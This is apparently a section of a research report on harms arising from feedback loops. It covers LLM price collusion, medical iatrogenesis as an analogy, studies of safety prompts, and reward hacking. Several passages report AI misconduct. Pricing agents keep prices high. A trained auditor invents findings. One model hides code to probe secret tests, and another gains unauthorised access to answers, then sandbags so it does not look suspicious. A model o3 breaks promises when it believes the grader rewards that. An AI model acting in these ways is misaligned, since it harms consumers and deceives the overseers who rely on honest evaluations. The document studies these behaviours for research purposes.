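The objection about speed does not apply to large language models, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each period, each model received up to 100 periods of price history and its own notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was a program.

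By the last 50 of 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions, which differed by a few words. One version included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were higher under the first version, and profits were close to a monopolist's. A lawyer checking either version would find nothing that suggests collusion.

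Fish and colleagues tested whether trying to avoid a price war was part of the reason the models set high prices. They returned the simulation to an earlier point, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The model then set substantially higher prices. This shows that such a note can raise prices, but not that this is usually why prices were high, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' original plans mentioned a price war. Much as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, each model responded to a rival's low price by keeping its own prices low for several periods.

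The August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2 and with firms that use different kinds of pricing program. Language models can also avoid competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose sales quantities for several products divided the market between them.

These are still simulated markets, but Fish and colleagues say that companies including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite 2026 research in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, although that comparison alone would not show that the programs coordinated.

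Competition law is poorly suited to the problem because it typically targets explicit agreements, and these programs make none. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning is about a company's duty to understand its own pricing technology and leaves open whether high prices are illegal when two programs learn them independently.

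### Steady prices that harm customers

Collusion between pricing programs causes no obvious disruption like the crash in share prices on 6 May 2010, which anyone watching could see within minutes. In 64% of Calvano and colleagues' main simulations, both programs settled on constant prices, and in most of the others prices repeated every two periods. Customers did slightly worse when prices were constant. Programs with constant prices captured 86% of the extra profit that collusion could yield, compared with 79% for those whose prices moved in cycles of three or more periods.

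Feedback amplified selling in the flash crash, but between two trained pricing programs it corrects disturbances. If one program cuts its price, the market returns within a few periods to a price that is too high. Each program may also be making the best possible response to the other, much as a performatively stable model is the best fit to the data it produces.

When the threat of punishment keeps both programs from cutting prices, the records contain no price wars, only steady prices from two firms. Calvano and colleagues revealed the threat by forcing one program to cut its price. Assad and colleagues could not force petrol stations to cut prices, so they detected the harm by comparing stations that faced competitors with stations that did not.

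## The comparison with harm caused by medical treatment

Most of the systems described so far did roughly what their makers had designed them to do, and harm followed anyway. Doctors have long used the word *iatrogenic*, literally "originating with the doctor", for a similar kind of harm, the kind caused by medical care itself. Several writers have applied the idea to AI, and how well it fits depends on whether the harms in both fields arise through the same mechanisms.

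### Harm to patients, to others and to society

Christakis (2009), in *Indirectly doing harm*, describes two men with tuberculosis. One takes the recommended drugs and his cough clears, but the drugs damage his liver, as they do in about 2% of patients his age. He dies of liver failure. The other has caught a strain that resists several drugs, and he dies within a month despite treatment with four drugs. Christakis blames such strains largely on the misuse of antibiotics, so this man died because of treatment other people had received.

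Christakis calls harm to people other than the patient "social iatrogenesis". The social critic Ivan Illich had already used the same term in a different sense in the 1970s, for one of three forms of harm:

- *Clinical iatrogenesis* is direct injury by treatment, such as a side effect or an infection after surgery.
- *Social iatrogenesis* occurs when medicine takes charge of more and more of ordinary life and so creates demand for its own services.
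- *Cultural iatrogenesis* is the loss of people's own ways of coping with pain, illness and death.

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui describes Illich's three forms of medical harm as a self-reinforcing loop. Injuries from treatment create demand for more treatment, and people who depend on treatment become less able to manage without it. The lonely chatbot user whom Dohnány and colleagues describe is in a similar position.

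### Better heart recordings and more deaths

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they also save lives. The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them a drug suppressed the extra beats, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the three drugs after an average of ten months:

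| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

There was about one additional death for every 22 patients treated, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial. They had used extra heartbeats as a proxy for danger and included only people in whom a drug had reduced them. The extra heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them did not prevent it. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which the measure improves while the goal gets worse. Engagement ranking can have a milder version of this problem.

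An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the danger. At the trial's death rates, an average of 1.5 out of 20 patients would die with the drugs and 0.6 without them, a difference that chance would easily hide. Drug companies' records on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the danger either, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). It became visible only when the drugs were compared with a placebo.

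The extra deaths do not meet this report's test for harm from a feedback loop, because the drugs would presumably have been just as dangerous if nobody had looked at the heart recordings. Feedback could still prolong the harm, because a doctor who saw the recordings improve had a reason to continue the treatment, much as a hospital has a reason to keep using a prognostic model that scores better after patients have died.

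### When a side effect looks like a new disease

In a *prescribing cascade*, one drug causes a side effect and a doctor treats it with a second drug. Gabapentin and pregabalin, which doctors often prescribe for pain, cause leg swelling in 7% to 10% of patients. Doctors may then prescribe a diuretic, which removes fluid from the body but can also harm the kidneys and cause dizziness and falls.

Growdon, Tjota and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making and Downstream Outcomes of the Gabapentinoid-Diuretic Prescribing Cascade*, reviewed the records of 120 American veterans who had probably been through this sequence. Doctors named the first drug as a possible cause of the swelling in only four cases, but considered heart failure in 47. Before prescribing the diuretic, they stopped the first drug for one patient, reduced the dose for another, and increased it for five. Within 60 days, 28 patients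 had problems that the diuretic might have caused, and six of them went to an emergency department or hospital.

One man in his 70s received gabapentin for nerve pain, then a diuretic for swelling, then potassium because his level fell after he started the diuretic. His case also shows how hard it is to identify a cascade, because the swelling could have come from the gabapentin or from heart failure, which tests found he had.

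Growdon and colleagues selected records in which a cascade was plausible, so their figures do not show how common cascades are. *Reducing prescribing cascades* cites a Canadian study of older adults with back pain. In that study, starting gabapentin or pregabalin raised the proportion who later received a diuretic by 0.7 percentage points. The increase is small for each patient, but these drugs are among the ten that American doctors prescribe most often to older adults.

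The diuretic's side effects are harm from a feedback loop, unlike the deaths in CAST. The first prescription changes the patient's symptoms, which become the reason for the next prescription. A bank makes the same mistake if it treats a default as new evidence of risk when its own high interest rate helped cause the default. In both cases the remedy is to ask whether an earlier decision caused the new problem. That is harder if nobody has the whole history, and 60% of the veterans had received the two drugs from different clinicians.

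### Finding more disease without preventing deaths

Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have troubled the patient. In South Korea, cheap ultrasound examinations of the neck became widespread after 1999. Annual diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose from 6.3 to 63.4 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2012, according to *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*. Deaths barely changed. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found no corresponding change in mortality between 2006 and 2015, while diagnoses rose sharply and then fell.

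The tumours were real, but most of the additional ones were small and probably harmless, while the treatment caused harm. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 Koreans who had thyroid surgery. The surgery damaged the neighbouring glands that control calcium in 11% of them and paralysed a vocal cord in 2%. Most people who have the surgery need replacement hormones for life.

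Overdiagnosis also makes a screening method look successful. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that people diagnosed in 2005 had 1.94 deaths from thyroid cancer for every 1,000 years lived after diagnosis, compared with 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013. Part of this fall was bound to occur as screening added harmless tumours to the count. Police software can look successful for a similar reason if its owners judge it by the crimes officers find where it sends them. The screening method and the software both help select the cases used to evaluate them.

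The same problem complicates the evidence on what happened when Korean doctors cut back. Kim and colleagues, who adjust for age differently, found that diagnoses fell from 91.9 per 100,000 in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015. The death rate among patients then rose from 0.76 to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. If every tumour that doctors no longer diagnosed was harmless, the smaller number of patients would raise the rate by a factor of about 1.8, to about 1.4. Some of the remaining increase may reflect shorter follow-up, because the data end in 2019 and patients with advanced cancer tend to die early. Kim and colleagues also suggest that doctors may have been missing dangerous tumours.

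Doctors can also make the opposite error and miss cases of a disease. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* simulates a disease whose severe cases are easier to recognise. In the simulation, research based on diagnosed patients makes the disease look rarer and more uniformly severe than it is. Doctors then miss more of the mild cases, which makes later research even more misleading.

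### An environment that adapts

Antibiotic resistance arises because treatment changes which bacteria survive. Suppose one bacterium in a million resists a drug, and each day the drug kills 99% of the others and none of the resistant ones. The ratio of resistant to vulnerable bacteria rises a hundredfold each day. After three days, about half the survivors are resistant, and the drug is much less useful to the next person who catches the infection.

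People adapt to algorithms too, although they may do so deliberately. In Jin and colleagues' example, the cutoff rose because some applicants inflated their scores, and the higher cutoff shut out some qualified applicants who were less able to inflate theirs. Like Christakis's second patient, these applicants were harmed by a response to what others did.

### "AI-trogenic" harm

In a blog post, *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, S. Tom de Kok proposes the term *AI-trogenic harm* for unintentional harm caused by AI in healthcare. His main example is the algorithm, sold by Optum, that used spending as a proxy for medical need and overlooked more than half of the Black patients with complex conditions. De Kok argues that bias, secrecy and a lack of accountability together produced the harm, and that fixing any one of them would not have removed it.

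De Kok also describes a possible amplifying loop in which bias reduces patients' trust, so they engage less with their care, which leads to poorer data and then to more bias. He gives no measurements of this loop and accepts that not all harms form loops.

One objection to a separate term is that "iatrogenic" already covers such cases. De Kok replies that iatrogenic harm usually comes from a specific act by a known person, whereas responsibility for an algorithm's harm is spread among developers, hospitals and the data. This overstates the difference, because responsibility for harm from medical treatment can also be dispersed. Prescribing cascades often involve two clinicians who each make a reasonable decision, and nobody can name the doctor who created a resistant strain of tuberculosis. A separate term may still help hospitals record harm that involves AI.

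### Can safety measures create the problem they treat?

Fukui makes a much stronger claim in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*. Alignment is the training and instructions that developers use to make a model behave safely and as they intend. Fukui has treated sexual offenders for two decades, and has seen them learn to describe their crimes in the way a treatment programme rewards while their behaviour stays the same. He argues that alignment has a similar effect on language models, and that the resulting failures create demand for more alignment.

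His evidence comes from 262 simulations. In each one, four AI agents spent seven simulated days in a closed facility and discussed increasingly difficult topics, including sex, punishment and whether to expel a member. At every turn an agent could speak publicly, whisper to another agent or record a private thought. Fukui counted private thoughts, sexual words and protective words, converted each count to a standard scale, and combined them into two indices:

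pathology = private thoughts + sexual words − protective words

dissociation = private thoughts + protective words − sexual words

In 121 of the simulations, all agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B and received no safety prompt, a standard one, or a heavy one that added six principles and told agents to check every output against them. Heavier prompts had no clear effect on the pathology index, with an estimated change of −0.14 standard deviations and a range of uncertainty from −0.58 to 0.29. Fukui then constructed the dissociation index from the pattern in the same data, and it rose by between 1.20 and 4.24 standard deviations.

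This second index can rise when a prompt works as intended as well as when it does harm. If a safety prompt added one unit of protective language, removed one unit of sexual language and changed nothing else, dissociation would rise by two units, even though the prompt had worked. Because pathology hardly changed, the formulas imply that the rise in private thoughts roughly equalled the combined change in wording. About half of the rise in dissociation therefore consists of safer language. The other half may partly reflect obedience, since the heavy prompt told agents to examine themselves.

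The content of the private thoughts is better evidence for Fukui's view. In an early sample of runs with the heavy prompt, 67% of these thoughts expressed conflict with what the agent had just said publicly, compared with none in English runs without a safety prompt. But one person did most of the classification, and Fukui acknowledges other possible explanations for the index.

The other 141 simulations tested censorship of one agent's sexual remarks, using four commercial models. In seven of eight combinations of model and language, pathology was higher when the censorship was hidden than when it was announced. Fukui's one-sided test puts the probability of this happening by chance at 3.5%, but it treats the eight results as independent, and the four models had taken part in the same conversations. When Fukui compared hidden censorship with no censorship, only one of the eight differences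 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Two models in Japanese showed more pathology with no censorship than with hidden censorship.

None of the simulations tested the loop itself, in which a safety measure causes a problem that leads to more of the same measure. Fukui calls the loop a theoretical prediction. He also changed only the prompts, so the results do not show what safety training does.

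Fukui's larger follow-up (2026) ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages with groups of ten agents. Giving every agent a safety prompt lowered the pathology index by 1.84 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. The Japanese result came from an exploratory study, and the prompt was in English even when the agents spoke Japanese. The prompts reduced pathology in eight of the languages. In the other eight, where prompts had seemed to fail or backfire, the average increase was not statistically significant.

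Fukui also tried a remedy that resembles the second drug in a prescribing cascade. He told agents to address people by name instead of appealing to group harmony. When two of ten Japanese-speaking agents received this instruction, those two had higher pathology scores than the rest, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In two other models, the English effect was again in the beneficial direction, but whether the Japanese backfire occurred depended on the model. The safety prompt also did not reliably increase protective language in those models, which makes the results harder to interpret.

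Together, the two preprints give developers a good reason to test safety prompts in more than one language. They do not support the broader claim that alignment inherently produces the disorders it is meant to prevent.

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) divided documents among several AI agents and asked for a single report on contradictions between sections. Across five successive Anthropic models, the agents came to miss fewer contradictions but raise more false alarms about documents that had none. This is a closer parallel to medicine, where a doctor who lowers the threshold for a positive test also misses fewer cases but gets more false positives. Fukui attributes the trend to stronger alignment, but successive models differ in many other ways.

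*Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* (2026) extends the argument to a psychiatric assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It quotes Anthropic's warning that repeatedly adjusting a model in response to evaluations could teach it to satisfy the evaluations rather than fulfil their purpose. That would be a feedback loop. The paper cites Fukui's corrective prompts as evidence that the danger is more than theoretical, but those experiments involved no training and so could not test it.

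### What developers can learn from medicine

The medical cases show that competent people can cause serious harm while trying to help. The drugs in CAST did suppress extra heartbeats, and Korean doctors did find real tumours. Investigators who look only for a malfunction or a careless employee would miss the harm in both cases. They would also miss much of the harm from feedback loops, such as prices that stay high because two pricing programs respond sensibly to each other.

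Harm alone is not enough reason to reject a treatment. Tuberculosis drugs damage some patients' livers, but untreated tuberculosis is deadly. Suppose a treatment saves ten of every 100 patients and kills five others who would have survived without it. Fewer people die with the treatment, yet a rule that only minimised the number of people a treatment made worse off would forbid it.

*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) examines a further difficulty with rules of this kind, which compare how each person would fare under different treatments. They can produce preferences that go round in a circle. A constructed example has three equally common types of patient, and the table gives their years of survival:

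| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Type 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose two thirds of patients do better with treatment A than with B, two thirds do better with B than with C, and two thirds do better with C than with A. A hospital that always switched to a treatment that harmed fewer people than its current one would never stop switching. Comparing average survival avoids this cycle, because the average is two years for every treatment, but an average can hide which patients are harmed. Developers comparing versions of an algorithm also have to choose between counting the people harmed and comparing averages.

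CAST also shows why a test should include the option of doing nothing. Without the placebo group, researchers could have compared two dangerous drugs and recommended the less dangerous one. For an algorithm, the equivalent of a placebo group might be a feed without engagement ranking or a ward without risk scores.

A decision not to act also needs evidence, as the uncertainty about missed tumours in Korea shows. People can also apply a warning too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's findings to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

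### Where the comparison fails

Patients can usually refuse a treatment after hearing about its risks. Residents of a heavily patrolled neighbourhood cannot refuse the patrols, and most of the patients whom the Optum algorithm passed over did not know how it used their data. Medical treatment can also harm people who never consented to it, as when unnecessary antibiotics contribute to resistance, but for many algorithms the lack of consent is normal.

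Doctors also have a professional duty to put the patient's interests first. The engineers who design a platform's ranking have no comparable relationship with its users, and its paying customers may be advertisers. Courts can impose some responsibility, as the Los Angeles jury did when it found Meta and YouTube negligent, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

A drug stays the same after its trial. The flecainide sold today is the same molecule that was tested in CAST, even if doctors give it to different patients. A retrained model may behave differently from the version that passed its tests, and the people it affects may have changed as well. Antibiotics are the closest medical parallel because bacteria adapt to them, but the drugs themselves don't change. A successful trial is therefore weaker evidence of lasting safety for an algorithm that keeps learning than for a drug.

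Finally, a platform may earn money from the behaviour that harms its users, for example when angry posts keep people on the site, and so have a financial incentive to let it continue. Medicine has such incentives too. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Holman's argument that the history of the drugs in CAST is a case of massive bias in favour of the companies that sold them. The difference is one of degree and depends on how a company makes its money.

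### Does the word excuse the makers?

Calling a harm "iatrogenic" may suggest that whoever caused it meant well and that the harm was a regrettable side effect. A company that caused harm could benefit from that impression. De Kok warns of "responsibility-laundering" and cites the example of a public relations firm working for the oil company BP, which promoted the term "carbon footprint". The term directed attention to consumers and away from large polluters.

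The best reply is that "iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment, whether or not anyone is to blame. A reader's comment on de Kok's post points out that a bruise from a blood test and hair loss from chemotherapy are both iatrogenic, although neither implies a mistake. An injury from the wrong operation is also iatrogenic, and the surgeon may well be liable for it.

Good intentions also become a weaker defence once the harm is known. Doctors who prescribed encainide before 1989 could say they expected it to help, but that defence was no longer open to anyone who gave it to the same kind of patient after reading the trial's results. Nor is it open to a company that keeps an algorithm running after its own tests have shown the damage.

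## Whether feedback or intelligence decides how a system fails

The systems described so far range from two fixed pricing rules to large language models, and some of the simplest did the most obvious damage. This suggests that the way a system's outputs return to it may reveal more about how it will fail than its intelligence does. The idea comes in two strengths:

- In the weak form, the design of the feedback tells us which failures are possible.
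- In the strong form, the design of the feedback also settles which failures occur, whatever the system's intelligence.

Let P(f | F, C) be the probability that a system fails in a particular way f, given its feedback design F and its capability C, which is how good it is at finding actions that score well. If the weak form is right, F determines which failures are possible. If the strong form is right, P(f | F, C) stays the same when C changes.

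If the strong form were true, a developer could study a small, cheap model and expect a large one with the same feedback to fail in the same ways. Under the weak form, the developer would know which dangers to look for but would still have to test each more capable model.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came close to the weak form in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he imagined a machine that learns military strategy from war games. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins on points but ruins the country. Wiener also warned that people react slowly and may notice the harm too late to stop a fast machine. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he compared such machines to the charm in the story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation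 for their son's death.

But Wiener did not hold the strong form. He pointed to a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel, and argued that machines can be dangerous because they go beyond their designers' limits.

### Three types of feedback

Wiener wrote mostly about the purpose that people give a machine. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, take a broader view of what can return to a system in use. They distinguish three types of feedback in reinforcement learning, which a heating system illustrates:

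- *Control feedback* changes the system's actions. A thermostat measures the temperature and turns the furnace on or off, always by the same rule.
- *Behavioural feedback* changes the rule. A smart thermostat checks how steady it has kept the temperature and adjusts how quickly it turns on the furnace.
- *Exogenous feedback* changes the world around the system. If many homes install smart thermostats, people may come to expect a different level of comfort, and the demand for electricity across a town may shift.

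Chatbots and social media have all three kinds of feedback. Control feedback occurs when a chatbot responds to the user's last message, and training on users' ratings adds behavioural feedback. Writers who produce more of what a ranking favours create exogenous feedback.

Gilbert and colleagues then link each of four design choices to a type of feedback and a characteristic risk. The examples in the table come from their discussion.

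| Design choice | Type of feedback | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | All three | Inappropriate flow of information between people or roles | A self-driving car that plans too briefly brakes hard at every stop sign, and one that plans too far ahead crawls along to save fuel |
| What counts as reward | Behavioural | Reward hacking | A program rewarded for getting closer to a goal goes around a maze instead of through it |
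| What the system can observe and do | Control | Regulatory capture, in which authorities adapt an activity to suit the system | A car that ignores costly information, such as pedestrians' eye movements, becomes the standard for road design |
| Whether several systems learn together | Exogenous | Goodhart's law | Trading programs react to one another, as in the flash crash of 2010 |

Gilbert and colleagues argue that these risks arise when designers specify the task, and that designers should therefore record their choices before deployment in a document called a Reward Report. They did not test whether each choice leads mainly to the risk listed beside it in the table, and the pairings are less tidy than they appear there. For example, Goodhart's law does not require several learners. A long planning horizon can also encourage reward hacking, as it did when a simulated recommender polarized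 users to get later clicks. The table works well as a checklist of what could go wrong, which is enough for the weak form.

### The argument for the thesis

The case for putting feedback first rests on three claims:

1. Simple systems can cause serious harm through feedback.
2. The same learner fails differently when its feedback changes.
3. Different learners fail alike when they have the same feedback.

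The first two claims support the weak form. The strong form also requires that different learners fail alike, even those more capable than any that exist today.

Amazon's $23 million book shows that a simple system can fail badly. DialecticEel (2022) makes a similar argument about social media in *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems*. A company's total effect on a person is roughly the strength of an average interaction multiplied by the time spent interacting, and neither has to depend on a complex algorithm. If one post could persuade every reader to give a company all their money, a simple program that tries different posts and repeats whatever earns most would soon show that post to everyone. Such a post may not exist, but a platform that rewards reach gives people a reason to try to write one.

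One reader of the essay, Dagon, objects that finding the post would almost certainly require a complex model, and perhaps a different post for each person. DialecticEel replies that people have an incentive to do this work themselves. If so, the algorithm can be simple, but the loop still contains a great deal of intelligence, supplied by the writers. Another reader expects a recommender much smarter than its viewers to do far more damage. If that is right, intelligence affects how bad the failure is even when the feedback stays the same.

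Some evidence also suggests that different learners fail in similar ways. Simple trial-and-error programs and GPT-4 both kept prices above the competitive level in the same simulated market. In the Baltimore simulations, every policing method showed signs of feedback, though their biases grew at different rates. These results cover only a few systems and don't show what a much more capable one would do.

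### The same learner with different rewards

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) gives a recent example of how changing the feedback changes the failure. Rosu and Wang trained Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. At first, they scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established.

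Rosu and Wang then based the reward on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This reward was harder to exploit, but the auditor also had to practise on models with nothing to hide to avoid raising too many false alarms. The best version scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the larger Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. The trained auditors all started from the same model, so its intelligence cannot explain why one invented findings and another did useful work.

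### An outer loop that reveals an incentive

A change in feedback can be much harder to notice than a new reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs. A recommender, for example, could predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users or by driving away the unpredictable ones. The paper calls the incentive to change inputs *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and *revealed* if the learner would pursue it given enough capacity and training.

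In one of their tests, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but reduces the next reward by 1, so a program that always defects gets −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues wanted a program that considered only its immediate reward, so defecting was correct. Cooperating represents the unwanted strategy of accepting a worse result now to change later conditions, as when a recommender shows an unpopular post to make the user easier to satisfy.

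An ordinary learning algorithm defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner still learned only from its immediate reward. But the learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

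This did not require any learner to plan ahead. The outer loop ranked the learners by their reward in the latest round. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it scores about 0, while one that usually defects scores about −0.5. Copying the higher-scoring learners therefore spreads cooperation.

The same thing happened in a prediction task without any reinforcement learning in the inner loop. The program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for both. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one number, the other number stopped varying in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and removed the other number's variance from the error in the next, so it reduced the total error if that variance was above 0.25. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but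 programs trained with population-based training often did.

#### Swapping the learners' environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. When a learner cooperates in one copy, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit. Cooperating therefore doesn't raise a learner's score relative to the others, so it gives the learner no advantage in the outer loop. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most cases, but with ten learners and replacement after every round, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

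The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article increased that type of user's interest in similar articles, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Because Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation, their results show that population-based training made the shifts larger, but give little evidence of how large they would be on a real platform.

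The experiments support the claim that the same learner fails differently under different feedback. But an outer loop also changes the learning algorithm, and Krueger and colleagues emphasise this interpretation. In their view, a performance measure specifies only the ends, and the choice of algorithm helps determine the means.

Another of their results is direct evidence against the claim that different learners fail alike. They gave the prisoner's dilemma to Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in the pricing simulations, without an outer loop and with no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning tends to repeat its last move, so its experience was mostly cooperation followed by cooperation (a reward of 0) and defection followed by defection (−0.5). This made the two moves look about equally good. The ordinary algorithm,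 given the same rewards, nearly always defected.

### Controllers and maximisers

Another proposal is to change the kind of goal. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of blog posts on psychology, contrasts reward maximisers, which always pursue more reward, with controllers, which act to keep a quantity at a target. If a postal service rewarded an AI for every delivery, the AI would have a reason to increase deliveries without limit. An AI designed to minimise delivery time might stage a coup to stop anyone from sending packages, but it would then have nothing left to do.

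Slime Mold Time Mold argues that controllers mostly fail by overreacting, underreacting, swinging back and forth or giving up. Such failures could be disastrous in a nuclear power plant, but they would not lead a system to consume the universe. If this is right, the form of a system's goal limits how much harm its failure can do, even if the system is intelligent.

An algorithm with a fixed target differs from one that maximises only once it can reach the target. Suppose a platform's algorithm has a target of 60 minutes of viewing per user each day, and users currently watch for 40. Until it finds a way to add the other 20 minutes, it has the same incentive to keep people watching as an algorithm that maximises viewing time.

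A controller can also have a target that never stops growing. Slime Mold Time Mold concedes this for controllers that regulate a rate of change, such as one for a greenhouse that must double its number of plants every week. After a year, the greenhouse would need about 4.5 quadrillion times its original number of plants.

Uncertainty creates a further problem. A reader of the post suggests that the postal AI might seize as much matter as possible to make sure that nobody could ever send a package again. A standard formula supports this objection. If x is the quantity a controller tries to hold at a target, then

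average squared error = (average of x − target)² + variance of x

When a controller's average result is on target, its remaining expected squared error is all variance. A controller that minimises squared error then has an incentive to make its surroundings more predictable, which may take a great deal of power. A thermostat cannot act on this incentive because it can only switch a furnace on and off, but an AI that could plan a coup might be able to.

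Slime Mold Time Mold replies that people and animals do not spend all their spare time gathering power, and usually seek it only when they lack the means to meet their needs. This is some evidence about creatures with many competing needs and limited abilities, but it may not apply to a machine with one target and far greater abilities.

Whether a system settles depends on the whole loop, including how its environment responds. The simulated pricing programs maximised profit and mostly settled on steady prices, while a controller with a short delay can produce swings that keep growing. The post therefore also overstates its case when it claims that reward maximisers are always unstable.

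### More capable systems find more exploits

The strong form of the view, that feedback alone decides how a system fails, does not easily explain why more capable systems exploit faults that weaker ones miss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan and colleagues trained agents of different capability on the same faulty rewards. The more capable agents often earned more reward but did worse at the intended task.

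In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged onto a motorway normally. Agents with larger networks learned to stop on the slip road, which held up the cars behind them but let the motorway traffic move faster. In a hypothetical case, if ten cars all travel at 20 metres per second after merging, their average speed is 20. If two cars stay stopped on the slip road while the other eight travel at 30, the average rises to 24.

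Some of these changes were abrupt, so testing slightly weaker agents would have given little warning. Krueger and colleagues found something similar in their news simulation. The outer loop increased the shifts in users only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60%, and it reduced them at low accuracy.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites more striking cases from newer models. In a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In another case, reported by Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because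 a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

These models differ from older ones in training as well as capability, so the cases do not isolate the effect of intelligence. But they do show a limit of the weak form. METR's tests were supposed to stay secret, but the model created a way to learn about them. A list of possible failures that covered only the intended feedback would have omitted this one. A complete list would have to include every channel the system could open for itself, and a more capable system can open more of them.

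### Aims that the reward did not specify

A system can also learn the wrong aim when nothing is wrong with its reward. Højmark and colleagues recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin had been during training. This is perhaps the clearest objection to the strong form, because both aims earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned. The difference between the aims appears only when conditions change.

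The same ambiguity affects language models. A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that tries to do what they want.

To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

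The grader's preferences had to conflict with the leaders' because, in early experiments, a model that learned one authority's preferences often attributed them to the others as well. A change in its behaviour therefore did not show which authority it was optimising for.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training:

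| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

When the early version believed that the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking a promise were about 2 times higher. For the late version, they were about 68 times higher. On 14 coding evaluations, later versions also shifted towards the style that the grader supposedly preferred, such as single or double quotation marks. Choices between other pairs of authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

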